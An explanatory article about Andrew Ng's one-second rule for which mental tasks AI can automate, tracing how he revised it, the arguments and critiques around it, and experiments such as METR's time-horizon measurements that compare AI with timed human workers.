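# Andrew Ng's one-second rule for which tasks AI can automate

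## What Ng said in 2016 and how he has revised it

The one-second rule is a rule of thumb for guessing which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) can take over from people. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, told business readers in November 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. At the time, Ng ran an AI group of about 1,200 people at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had previously been the founding lead of the Google Brain research team and the director of Stanford University's AI laboratory. He had also co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and he later taught the rule in his own courses to people well outside the industry.

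The rule is about quick tasks. Many people also take it to mean that AI can't do tasks that need more than a second or so of thought, but that is a separate claim and needs separate evidence.

### The article

Executives kept asking Ng how AI would affect their industries and how they could use it. Ng (2016) answered in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, published by *Harvard Business Review* on November 9. He wrote that AI would transform many industries but that the types in use were "still extremely limited." Almost all the recent progress came from one type, supervised learning, in which software takes some input A and quickly produces a simple response B. Ng offered the one-second rule as a guide to what supervised learning could do.

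Ng gave three examples of valuable work that people do in under a second: examining security video for suspicious behavior, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding and removing abusive posts online. He called such tasks "ripe for automation," but added that they often fit into a larger business process and that companies would have to work out the connections. This caveat matters because the rule covers tasks rather than whole jobs. A task is one piece of work with an input and a result, while a job combines many tasks with responsibility for them. On another occasion, Ng extended the rule toward jobs. He described a security guard's work as a series of one-second judgments and concluded that AI could take over much of the job. That conclusion needs an extra assumption, since a guard who spots something odd still has to decide what to do about it.

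### Supervised learning, neural networks and language models

In supervised learning, engineers train software on many pairs of an input A and the correct output B, so that it can produce B for a new A. For a spam filter, A is an email and B is a yes or no for whether the email is spam. For speech recognition, A is a recording and B is the transcript. Ng warned business readers that the method needs a huge amount of data, such as tens to hundreds of thousands of labeled pictures for a photo tagger or tens of thousands of hours of audio for speech recognition.

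Most of the best systems used a neural network to learn the mapping. Ng, in *AI is the New Electricity*, a 2017 talk at Stanford's business school, explained the idea with house prices. Plot the prices of many houses against their sizes and draw the straight line that fits best. A price can't fall below zero, so let the line go flat there. A single artificial neuron computes exactly that:

price = max(0, *w* × size + *b*)

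Training means finding the numbers *w* and *b* that bring the predicted prices close to the real ones. A network strings many neurons together in layers. One neuron in the first layer might estimate how big a family the house suits from its size and number of bedrooms. Another might estimate school quality from the zip code and the wealth of the neighborhood, and a third might estimate how walkable the area is. A neuron in the next layer uses these estimates to output a price. Engineers supply the As and Bs but don't have to pick the in-between quantities, because training adjusts the numbers in every layer until the errors shrink. Ng said that students often seem slightly disappointed by how simple this is. He told them that most of a network's skill comes from the data. Baidu, for example, had trained its face recognition system on 200 million images.

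In 2016 Ng associated A-to-B software with simple responses. He now teaches beginners that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also rest on supervised learning. An LLM is a very large neural network that takes a stretch of text as input and predicts the next word. Ordinary text supplies the training pairs, so nobody has to label it. In the sentence "the kettle is on the stove," for example, "the kettle" is followed by "is," and "the kettle is" by "on." Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. The model can write a whole essay by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

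### What the wording covers

Ng's rule refers to a "typical person," which leaves out specialists. A radiologist may spot a tumor at a glance, but most people can't, so the rule doesn't cover reading X-rays. Ng was still optimistic about AI for medical images, because he thought AI tends to progress fastest on tasks that some human can already do.

"Mental task" leaves out work with the hands. Hairdressing was Ng's stock example of an industry that AI would not transform, because he had no idea how to build a robot to replace his hairdresser. (A robotics professor in one audience replied that for most people's hairstyles she agreed, but that a robot could manage his.)

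The "less than one second" refers to thinking time. Someone who hears a ten-second recording spends ten seconds listening but hardly any time working out the words, and Ng treats speech recognition as a quick task. This makes the limit fairly flexible. People can't easily time their thinking separately from their looking, listening and typing, and a long task may pass or fail depending on how finely one divides it. Translating a page, for example, could count as one slow task or several hundred quick ones.

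Ng qualified the rule with "probably," so a single counterexample can't disprove it. At Stanford he described the patterns he saw across dozens of AI projects as "80 or 90% true," but he gave no figure for the rule itself. He also didn't say how near the "near future" was, so in 2016 a defender could answer any failure with "not yet." Ten years later that answer is less convincing, and a task that people do in a second and AI still can't do ought to count against the rule.

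Under Ng's rule, if a task is quick, AI can probably do it. This doesn't imply that AI can't do longer tasks. An AI system that drafts a good contract therefore doesn't refute the rule, although it does show how much the rule leaves out.

Ng told the Stanford audience that his heuristic had both false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a task that people do in under a second but AI can't do well enough, such as reading the hand signals of people in the road, an example Ng later suggested. A false negative is a task that takes people much longer than a second but that AI can do. Strictly speaking, the rule can't have false negatives, because it covers only quick tasks. They arise when people also use it to rule out slower ones.

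Ng knew that the one-second rule would miss one large group of tasks. In *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, a talk to engineers from the same period, he gave a second rule, that AI can often predict the next outcome of something that happens repeatedly. Examples include whether a user will click on an ad, or how long a dinner delivery will take from a particular restaurant to a particular address at a given hour. A person can't reliably answer these questions by thinking quickly, but a company with records of millions of clicks or deliveries can train software to predict the answers. Ng thought ad prediction was probably the most lucrative use of the technology. He also called both rules highly flawed, with many counterexamples.

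### From Baidu's product managers to Twitter

The rule started as advice to product managers at Baidu, who decide what features a product should have before engineers build it. They were struggling to work out where AI could fit. Ng said somebody else had earlier told them to assume that AI could do anything. He admitted that this had led to some progress but thought his own rule was a bit better. He described product managers running around Baidu looking for things they could do in less than a second.

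The one-way form of the rule works well enough for finding product ideas, since someone looking for a few promising ones loses little by missing others. It doesn't help an executive who wants to know which jobs AI won't affect, because it gives no information about slow tasks.

Ng's wording changed as he repeated the rule in 2017. In *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*, Lashinsky (2017) reported on a January onstage interview with him and kept both the phrase "mental task" and the hedge that a computer could "likely" take the task over. Later that year, at a technology conference at MIT, Ng began the sentence with "Anything a typical person can do" (*The State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). He still specified less than a second of thinking, but "anything" is a bolder opening than "a mental task."

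Ng also tweeted the rule, and it was poorly received. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, recalled that people had "summarily derided" him and filled the replies with counterexamples. Another, who had seen several of Ng's talks, blamed the tweet's brevity. In the talks, Ng explained the product managers' problem before giving the rule, and the commenter said that without that background he came across as "an AI crackpot instead of an AI realist." The commenter thought the top reply argued from the limits of existing AI, while Ng was trying to suggest what to build next.

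This defense is only partly convincing. The *Harvard Business Review* article does not include the Baidu story either. In it, Ng offered the rule to executives in general as a measure of how disruptive the technology would be.

### "AI for Everyone"

Ng discussed the rule more fully in *AI For Everyone*, a course for people without a technical background. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended the course to novices in *Andrew Ng's AI For Everyone* (March 2019). Ng again called the rule imperfect, but this time he explicitly tied it to supervised learning. His new examples were locating other cars on the road, seeing whether a phone has a scratch, and transcribing speech.

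He then named two things that make a project more likely to succeed: a simple concept and plenty of data. He had no formal definition of "simple," but it meant roughly something that takes a person less than a second of thought, or at most a very few seconds, so this criterion is largely the old rule. The larger change was the data requirement, which the 2016 article had described as a general weakness of the technology and the course made part of the test. Ng also warned that a system may do poorly on inputs that differ from its training examples. If it has learned to detect pneumonia from clean X-rays at one hospital, it may fail at another where patients lie at an angle, a change that a human doctor would handle easily.

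In the course Ng also used the rule to identify tasks that AI may not be able to do. He introduced it as a way to decide what supervised learning "may or may not be able to do," and gave market research as an example of the latter. A person can't write a 50-page market report in a second, he said, and he doubted that any team in the world knew how to get AI to write one. The 2016 sentence doesn't support that inference, which treats one second of thought as the boundary between what AI can and can't do. Many people had already understood the rule that way.

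His other main example came from customer service. A customer emails an online shop to say that a toy arrived two days late and she missed her niece's birthday, and asks whether she can return it. Ng said AI could sort that email into refunds, shipping or other, but could not write two or three paragraphs of suitable, sympathetic prose in reply. He expected a system trained on a thousand sample replies to answer everything with "Thank you for your email" or to produce gibberish, and he wasn't sure that 100,000 samples would be enough.

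ChatGPT made that example out of date. In a thread on the course's own forum, *“What machine learning can and cannot do” should be updated*, a learner named Volo posted a serviceable reply that ChatGPT had written to the toy customer. Another learner had asked ChatGPT for the 50-page report, on the fashion industry, and called the results "unbelievable." These were single attempts by enthusiasts, and nobody in the thread checked the market research. But one good reply is enough to show that the email task was possible.

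A participant in another thread with the same title got an even warmer letter. Volo's prompt had included the shop's 30-day return policy. This participant's prompt didn't include a policy, but ChatGPT still promised the customer a full refund, including shipping fees. The prose was fine, but the shop might not have agreed to the terms.

Ng's reasoning holds up better than his example. He said that a thousand emails, or even a hundred thousand, might be too few to learn from, and LLMs got around that by learning from enormous amounts of other text. He misjudged where the data could come from. When learners asked whether the lesson would change, a staff member answered "Not any time soon," and the thread ended with a remark that generative AI was advancing faster than the course materials could. On June 27, 2025, Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, released *AI for Everyone* (2025) on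 its own platform. The syllabus still included a lesson called "What machine learning can and cannot do." The updated course explains LLMs, and it still describes a simple concept as something a person can do with less than a second of thought.

### The fresh graduate

Ng had already proposed a different test for LLMs. In the 2023 course *Generative AI for Everyone*, he suggests asking whether a fresh college graduate could complete the task by following only the instructions in the prompt. The graduate could probably tell whether an email is a complaint or whether a restaurant review is positive, and so can an LLM. If the graduate knew nothing about a company, they could write only a bland press release about it. Given the basic facts, both the graduate and the model would do decently.

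Ng specifies that the graduate has a lot of general knowledge but no web search, knows nothing about your business and has had no training in it. You also get a different graduate each time, because the model does not remember earlier conversations. He calls this rule imperfect too, since graduates can do some things that LLMs can't, and vice versa.

Ng's revised rule has no time limit, so it doesn't matter whether the graduate needs an hour or an afternoon to write the press release. The test now depends on what the worker knows and what the prompt contains, which was also the problem with the generous refund. The rule is also now a question, "Could a graduate do this?", and managers can rule a task out if the answer is no, whereas the 2016 sentence could only rule tasks in.

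Several of the conditions no longer apply. Chat assistants can now search the web, so they are not limited to information from before their training cutoff. Many also keep a memory of earlier conversations. Ng told his students that many models accepted prompts of only a few thousand words; leading models now accept hundreds of thousands. He advised against giving LLMs tables of numbers, but they can now write and run programs to analyze them. His warning that LLMs make things up still applies. An updated test would use a graduate with an internet connection, the company's files and some memory of earlier work, because the 2023 version rules out work that current systems can do.

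Ng's more recent public remarks have been more about jobs than about a cut-off for tasks. He still calls AI "limited" in devi-mag's *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans* (2025), a repost of an NBC News story. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017), a write-up of a talk he gave there, quoted him calling it "extremely limited" beside human intelligence. But his emphasis has shifted since 2016, when he ended his article by warning that job displacement was the biggest harm AI was likely to do to individuals in the short term. In 2025 he urged everybody to learn to code because AI tools had made it easier, and he called the opposite recommendation "some of the worst career advice ever given." His advice assumes that AI can help with work that takes a person much longer than a second, such as writing a program, and that people will still have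 a job to do when it does.

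## Arguments about whether thinking time predicts automation

Ng defended the one-second rule on practical grounds. In his Stanford talk, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, he gave three reasons why AI advances fastest on tasks that people can already do. First, a person who does the task proves that it is possible. Radiologists can find the answer in a scan, whereas predicting the stock market may be impossible for anyone. Second, people can supply the training data. A company can pay doctors to label thousands of scans, for example. Third, people can help correct the software's mistakes. If it misses a tumor, engineers can ask a doctor why she thinks the patient has cancer and build her answer into the next version. Ng added that progress often slows once software overtakes people, because they can no longer provide this help.

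None of these reasons depends on the task taking only a second. An accountant who spends a week on a company's books also proves that the task is possible, leaves examples behind and can explain her decisions. The third reason applies even more strongly to slower work, since people can usually say how they did a long calculation but not how they recognized a face.

The second reason does favor quick tasks, because people can label examples of them quickly. If a system needs 100,000 labeled examples, one person could label them all in about 28 hours at one second each. At one hour each, the job would take that person about 50 years of full-time work. This is a good reason to start with quick tasks when training depends on hand-labeled data, but it became weaker once LLMs could learn from text that people had already written for other purposes.

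### Counting steps in the brain

A different argument ties the rule to time much more directly. Neurons are slow, so a quick judgment can involve only a few steps in sequence:

number of steps = thinking time ÷ time per step

If each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, a 0.1-second judgment allows 10 steps in sequence, and a one-second judgment allows 100. Billions of neurons can work at the same time during each step, so the total computation may be huge. But the chain of steps from input to answer is short, and a neural network with one layer for each step might be able to copy it.

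Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), credited the observation about steps to a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues restated it in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987), noting that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. At a few milliseconds per step, that allows roughly a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, applied the same limit to perception, memory and understanding sentences, and concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

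These researchers wanted to rule out certain theories of the mind. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, used the same arithmetic to predict what machines could do. In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest blog post from January 2015, he reasoned that a human neuron fires at most 100 times a second, or about 10 times in 0.1 seconds. He concluded that a large network with 10 layers should be able to do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds. He added that the network might have to be big, but not impossibly big, because the brain isn't. He called this a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact.

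In 2015, Sutskever told the interviewer David Beyer that the hypothesis had motivated his earlier work on image recognition with Alex Krizhevsky, in which they trained larger networks than anyone before them and got much better results. On the other hand, ten layers was a convenient number because it was about as many as engineers could manage. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Sutskever and Jeff Dean of Google both spoke of having "recipes" for training 10-layer networks.

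The argument also covered less time than Ng's rule. Sutskever had in mind networks of 10 to 20 layers, and the best object recognition networks had 20 to 25. At one layer per 10 milliseconds, 25 layers correspond to a quarter of a second, and a full second would take 100.

Like the rule, the argument works in only one direction. It gives a reason to expect that a 10-layer network can do what people do in 0.1 seconds, but no reason to think it can't do what takes them longer. Sutskever himself easily trained a small network to do one such task, sorting ten numbers between 0 and 63, which would take most people much longer than a second.

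### Neurons, layers and training

The arithmetic assumes that a layer of artificial neurons can do as much as biological neurons do in one step. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Sutskever for treating the two kinds of neuron as equivalent and called such theorizing "incredibly simplistic."

There is good evidence that artificial and human neurons aren't equivalent. The artificial neuron in Ng's house-price example multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. No choice of weights will make it respond to either of two inputs alone but output zero when both arrive together. A branch of a single human neuron can do this, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025).

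*Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of research on dendrites, describes a 2003 finding by Poirazi and Mel that imitating a neuron takes an artificial network of at least two layers. They were predicting only how often the neuron fires. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict when it fires, to the millisecond, and needed five to eight layers. If each biological step took eight layers to copy, 0.1 seconds of thought would need 80 layers and a full second would need 800.

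That is probably too pessimistic, because a machine may not have to copy everything a neuron does to get the same answer. Sutskever also pointed out that if biological neurons are noisy, the brain may instead need many of them to do the work of one artificial neuron.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had a more basic doubt about whether the firing of neurons was always the right thing to count, since chemical processes in the brain run on many different time scales. They concluded that the hundred-step limit "excludes nothing." They were mainly objecting to the use of the limit against theories in which the mind manipulates symbols, arguing that symbols can be processed in parallel too. But their doubt about what counts as a step applies equally to Sutskever's ten layers.

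So the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the general point is stronger. Even 800 steps is far fewer than the millions that programs needed in the 1980s, and it was reasonable to expect that fairly shallow networks could recognize objects and speech.

Sutskever was clear that even if a suitable network exists, training may not find it. In one experiment, he tried to teach networks parity, deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. He succeeded with strings of 25 and 29 digits but never with 31. A small network with the right weights can solve the 31-digit problem, so the obstacle was finding those weights. His explanation was that training begins with obvious correlations between input and output and works up to subtler ones. Parity has no obvious correlations to start from, because no single digit gives any hint of the answer.

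Quick human judgments may be easier to learn because parts of the input hint at the answer. A patch of fur, for instance, makes a cat more likely. But timing how long a person takes on a task doesn't show whether the input contains such hints. Sutskever wrote that it was impossible to know ahead of time whether a network would solve a given problem, although success on a similar problem was often a good guide.

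### Reasoning in writing

A person given Sutskever's 31 digits would go along the string keeping track of "odd" or "even", rather than try to see the answer at a glance. Each step is trivial, and she would finish in perhaps half a minute.

LLMs can now do the same thing by writing out their working. Each word takes one pass through all the model's layers, so the number of sequential steps per word is fixed. But if one word records a partial result, the pass for the next word can start from there. A model with 100 layers that writes 500 words of working can take up to 50,000 sequential steps. A chain of neurons that takes 10 milliseconds per step would need more than eight minutes to complete that many.

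Because of this, the step limit is no longer a reason to expect AI to handle only quick tasks. Sutskever had seen the principle early on. He told Beyer that neural networks do a great deal in parallel but get their power from sequential steps, so models that can take more of those steps should be able to do more. An LLM that reasons in writing makes a series of short judgments, like Ng's security guard, and nobody has to divide up the task for it in advance.

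With extra steps, a wrong partial result can spoil everything after it, and the model has to learn which steps to take. Sutskever returned to the subject in a talk at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, which CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning* transcribes in part. He said that deep learning had so far mostly copied human intuition, the kind of processing people do in 0.1 seconds, and that this made it very predictable. He added that reasoning was starting to appear, and that the more a system reasons, the less predictable it becomes.

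### Are quick tasks simple?

Several critics have denied that AI can do the quick tasks the rule covers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, cited the rule in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) as an example of the hype that leads to disappointment. He argued that machines could not do many things that people do in a second, such as reliably understanding a sentence. He also pointed out that no healthy person would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as an image recognition system had done.

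Ng's hedges leave room for failures in 2018, and researchers had designed the turtle's surface to fool the software. Ordinary turtles caused no such trouble. But this defense doesn't work for every job on Ng's list, because some of them involve people who try to fool the software. People who post abuse try to get past the filter, and burglars who know there is a camera try to avoid detection.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that Ng's rule vastly underestimates how complex unconscious perception and thought are. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that make people too optimistic about AI, including the belief that what is easy for people must be easy for machines. Mitchell traced this belief to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who said that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond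 level," which he described as the time it takes to recognize your mother. Simon meant that researchers could study reasoning and leave perception aside. In her view, Ng's rule echoes Simon's assumptions.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already reversed Simon's remark in his essay *Waking Up from the Boolean Dream*, arguing that everything of interest happens *below* 100 milliseconds. He considered recognizing your mother the hard part, so a theory that starts after that recognition leaves out most of what needs explaining.

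Mitchell also relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, since the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving developed over a billion years, while conscious reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. People therefore notice the effort of long division but not the much greater processing needed to cross a room.

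If Moravec's paradox held for every task, Ng's rule would be nearly backwards, because quick, effortless tasks would be the last ones AI could automate. But the difficulty of automating them depended partly on how people built the machines. A programmer who writes rules by hand has to know how the task is done, and people don't know how they recognize a face. Supervised learning avoids this problem because the programmer needs only pictures of faces labeled with the right names. Mitchell accepted that deep learning, unlike the older symbolic AI, does deal with perception. Moravec's other example, mobility, falls outside Ng's rule, which is about mental tasks.

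For the same reason, Mitchell's comparison with Simon is unfair to the 2016 article. Simon thought researchers could ignore fast processes, whereas Ng thought companies could automate them with enough data, which doesn't require the processes to be simple. He told his Stanford audience that "we have almost no idea how the human brain works." In his later course, however, Ng came very close to the mistake Mitchell describes when he equated "simple" with about a second of thought.

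Mitchell was also right that a task can look easier in the data than it is. She described how networks learn shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to give the right answer in the training examples but fail elsewhere. A person who glances at a street draws on a lifetime of knowledge about children, balls and drivers, most of which matters only on unusual days. A system trained on ordinary days may match that person's judgment for months without having learned any of it. So the rule may hold for a task's usual cases but not for its rare ones, which matter most in a task like avoiding pedestrians.

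Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but LLMs now do it routinely. She also cited Marcus's example of charades, which he thought much harder for AI than the board game Go because it requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

Mark Bishop went further than either of them in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2020), arguing that computers can't understand anything, however well they perform. Even if he is right, the rule could still hold. A company that wants abusive posts removed needs software that removes the right posts, whether or not it understands them. A lack of understanding would matter to the rule only if it caused mistakes, which people can count.

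### From one second to one year

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a time scale, starting at one second, to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) a less all-or-nothing idea. A system counts as a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most specialists on most mental tasks when the specialists get only time *t* for each task and the AI has no time limit. A one-second AGI would have to beat specialists at tasks such as recognizing objects and answering trivia questions, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

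Ng's rule by itself gives no reason to think that slow tasks are harder for AI. Ngo's scale depends on that claim, so he had to defend it. He argued that staying coherent over a long time is difficult even for people. As an LLM works for longer, it moves further from anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can gather fewer examples. Better training could reduce these practical obstacles, and they don't set a boundary at one second or any other length of time.

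A commenter who had worked on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, objected that a quick answer can depend on long prior study. The commenter had spent a month or two puzzling over an unusual new lidar design. After that, if someone suggested a weaker laser, the commenter could immediately start listing the consequences, even if the question was new. Similarly, the physicist Edward Witten could give snap answers about string theory that were far beyond the AI of 2023, and a chess grandmaster could beat GPT-4 with one second per move.

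Ngo replied that learning about the new lidar was itself a one-month task, so his framework would call for a one-month AGI. He thought it would be unfair to test an AI on the very questions one expert had spent months studying. This reply preserves the scale only by counting some of the expert's earlier study toward the task's length, and there is no obvious rule for how much to count. The commenter also thought that the kind of work mattered, not just its length. AI could probably soon summarize a 10,000-page book, which might take a person a month, but a month of inventing new concepts would be harder for it. Ngo answered that a good expert's month-long summary would also involve working out a web of ideas, and would be harder to beat than the commenter supposed.

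Sutskever's version of the step argument deliberately includes experts. He wrote that if even one person in the world can do a complex task in a fraction of a second, a large network with the right connections could do it too. Forming those connections is what takes an expert months of learning, so thinking time measures the work of using knowledge but not the work of acquiring it.

Ng limits his rule to what a "typical person" can do, which avoids part of this problem. Witten and the grandmaster aren't typical, so their snap answers don't count against the rule. Typical people's knowledge is also easier to teach a machine, because millions of them can label the examples. But typical people have private knowledge too. Almost anyone can tell from one word on the phone that their mother is upset, because they have known her for years.

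## Experiments that compare AI with people on the clock

The most direct way to test the one-second rule is to time people on a set of tasks, give AI the same tasks and compare the results. Researchers have done this with pictures that people recognize in a fraction of a second and with programming projects that take people days. The quick tasks test Ng's claim, while the long ones test a stronger claim that many people read into it, that AI can automate only quick tasks.

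### Pictures people understand at a glance

*How hard can it be?* (2017) measured the difficulty of 11,540 pictures by how long crowd workers took to decide whether each one contained a given kind of object. It is hard to time a glance this way, because a response time also includes the time it takes to give the answer, which has little to do with seeing.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues avoided this problem in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023) by flashing each picture on a screen for a set time and then asking people what the object was. A picture's minimum viewing time was the shortest flash that let people recognize the object. Image recognition systems did well on pictures that people recognized from a brief flash, but their accuracy dropped steeply on pictures that people needed longer to recognize. Most of the pictures in the two collections tested were easy, which inflated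 the systems' overall scores.

This supports Ng's rule, at least for naming the object in a photograph. The less time people needed, the better the machines did.

Fu and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result for the rule with BLINK, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), which also used the questions, describes them as solvable "within a blink." The tasks include judging the depth of points in a picture, saying which of two points has the darker surface, and finding the piece that completes a jigsaw. People got about 96% of the answers right. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), got 51%. Guessing would have got about 38%.

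By Ng's definition, these were false positives of the rule. A defender could reply that Ng had in mind software trained for one particular task, and nobody had trained GPT-4V specifically to compare depths. Fu and colleagues' results support that reply, since specialist vision software did much better on these problems. So in 2024 a company could often have automated one of these judgments with specialist software, but not with a chatbot.

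A year later, *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a harder test of perception and reasoning, still found "notable limitations" in vision-language models, which often relied on superficial features of an image. Writing out their reasoning helped only partly, because a model that misread the image at the start then reasoned from its mistake.

Counting is another weakness. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to count the black stones in artificial pictures of Go boards. It was always right up to 49 stones, the most on any board in its training data, and almost always wrong from 50 upward. Yet the same model could count characters in a line of text perfectly up to 99. A simple statistical tool could also recover the correct number of stones from the model's internal activity, so the model had the information but didn't turn it into the right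 answer.

Counting 50 stones takes a person much longer than a second, so Ng's rule doesn't strictly apply. But the task does fit his warning that a system may fail on inputs that differ from its training examples.

The best models of 2026 have much less trouble with quick questions in text. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. It correctly answered all 48 questions on a test of physical intuition and 99% of 4,500 "Sally-Anne" questions. In the classic version, someone moves an object while Sally is out of the room, and the test-taker has to say where she will look for it. Astra did far worse on small puzzles, solving only 15% of KenKen grids (a relative of sudoku) and 24% of crossword questions, but those take people more than a second.

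The quick tasks that AI still can't do are therefore most likely to involve images, especially judging depth, matching shapes and counting. The evidence is weaker for the latest models, because *BLINK-Twice* tested models from 2025 and the Go researchers used a model they had trained for the purpose.

### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measurements of longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which turns Ngo's idea of rating AI by task length into a measurement.

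METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, so METR's range overlaps with Ng's. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script, a file of commands, from four file names. Another 97 tasks take between a minute and 30 hours. A typical task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The last seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

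METR then hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. They made their own estimates for the 21 tasks without usable times.

Next they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

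chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time people take, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve means finding the other two numbers, *β* and *h*, for each model. *β* measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is its time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the time horizon is the length of task at which the model has an even chance of succeeding.

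A 50% success rate is too low for most work. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%. For a model with a two-hour horizon at 50%, that means tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical, the same model would have about a 20% chance on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. METR doesn't publish a figure for 99% success, which would require testing models on many more tasks, and very short ones.

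The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long it takes the AI, which usually works several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also addresses how finely to divide up a task, which Ng left open. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new fault.

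### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of only 2 seconds. Even on tasks close to Ng's limit, it failed about half the time. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years. Across all the leading models they tested, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months, and o3 was ahead of that trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time succeeded almost every time on short software tasks.

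Horizons kept growing. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes later in 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that last number literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed how long people would take on many of them. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but the newest models could do most of those too. By May, METR was labeling any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

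In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal summarized the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), partly from a report in The Information. Models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 72,000 times as long as GPT-2's two seconds. But most of the human times for the new tasks were estimates, so "about a week" is a rough figure.

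ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with different assumptions about errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than any single model's horizon. A factor of 2.3 also makes little difference when comparing a horizon with one second.

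According to METR, AI agents struggle with longer tasks more because they have trouble stringing many actions together than because they lack the skill for any one step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. On this account, AI doesn't stop working at any particular task length, and anything that makes single steps more reliable or helps the agent notice its errors lets it complete longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of this when they read through failed runs. GPT-4 had often repeated an action that had already failed, and the later o1 rarely did.

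They also found a sudden drop in success between tasks of under a minute and tasks of over a minute. But the short tasks are all single steps, and the longer ones come from different collections, so the type of task changed at the same point as the length. The drop therefore doesn't establish a time boundary like the one people read into Ng's rule.

### Equally long tasks can be very different for AI

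Human time predicts AI success quite well across METR's whole range, from seconds to hours, but it can be almost useless within narrower ranges. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They let the data determine how difficulty changes with human time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

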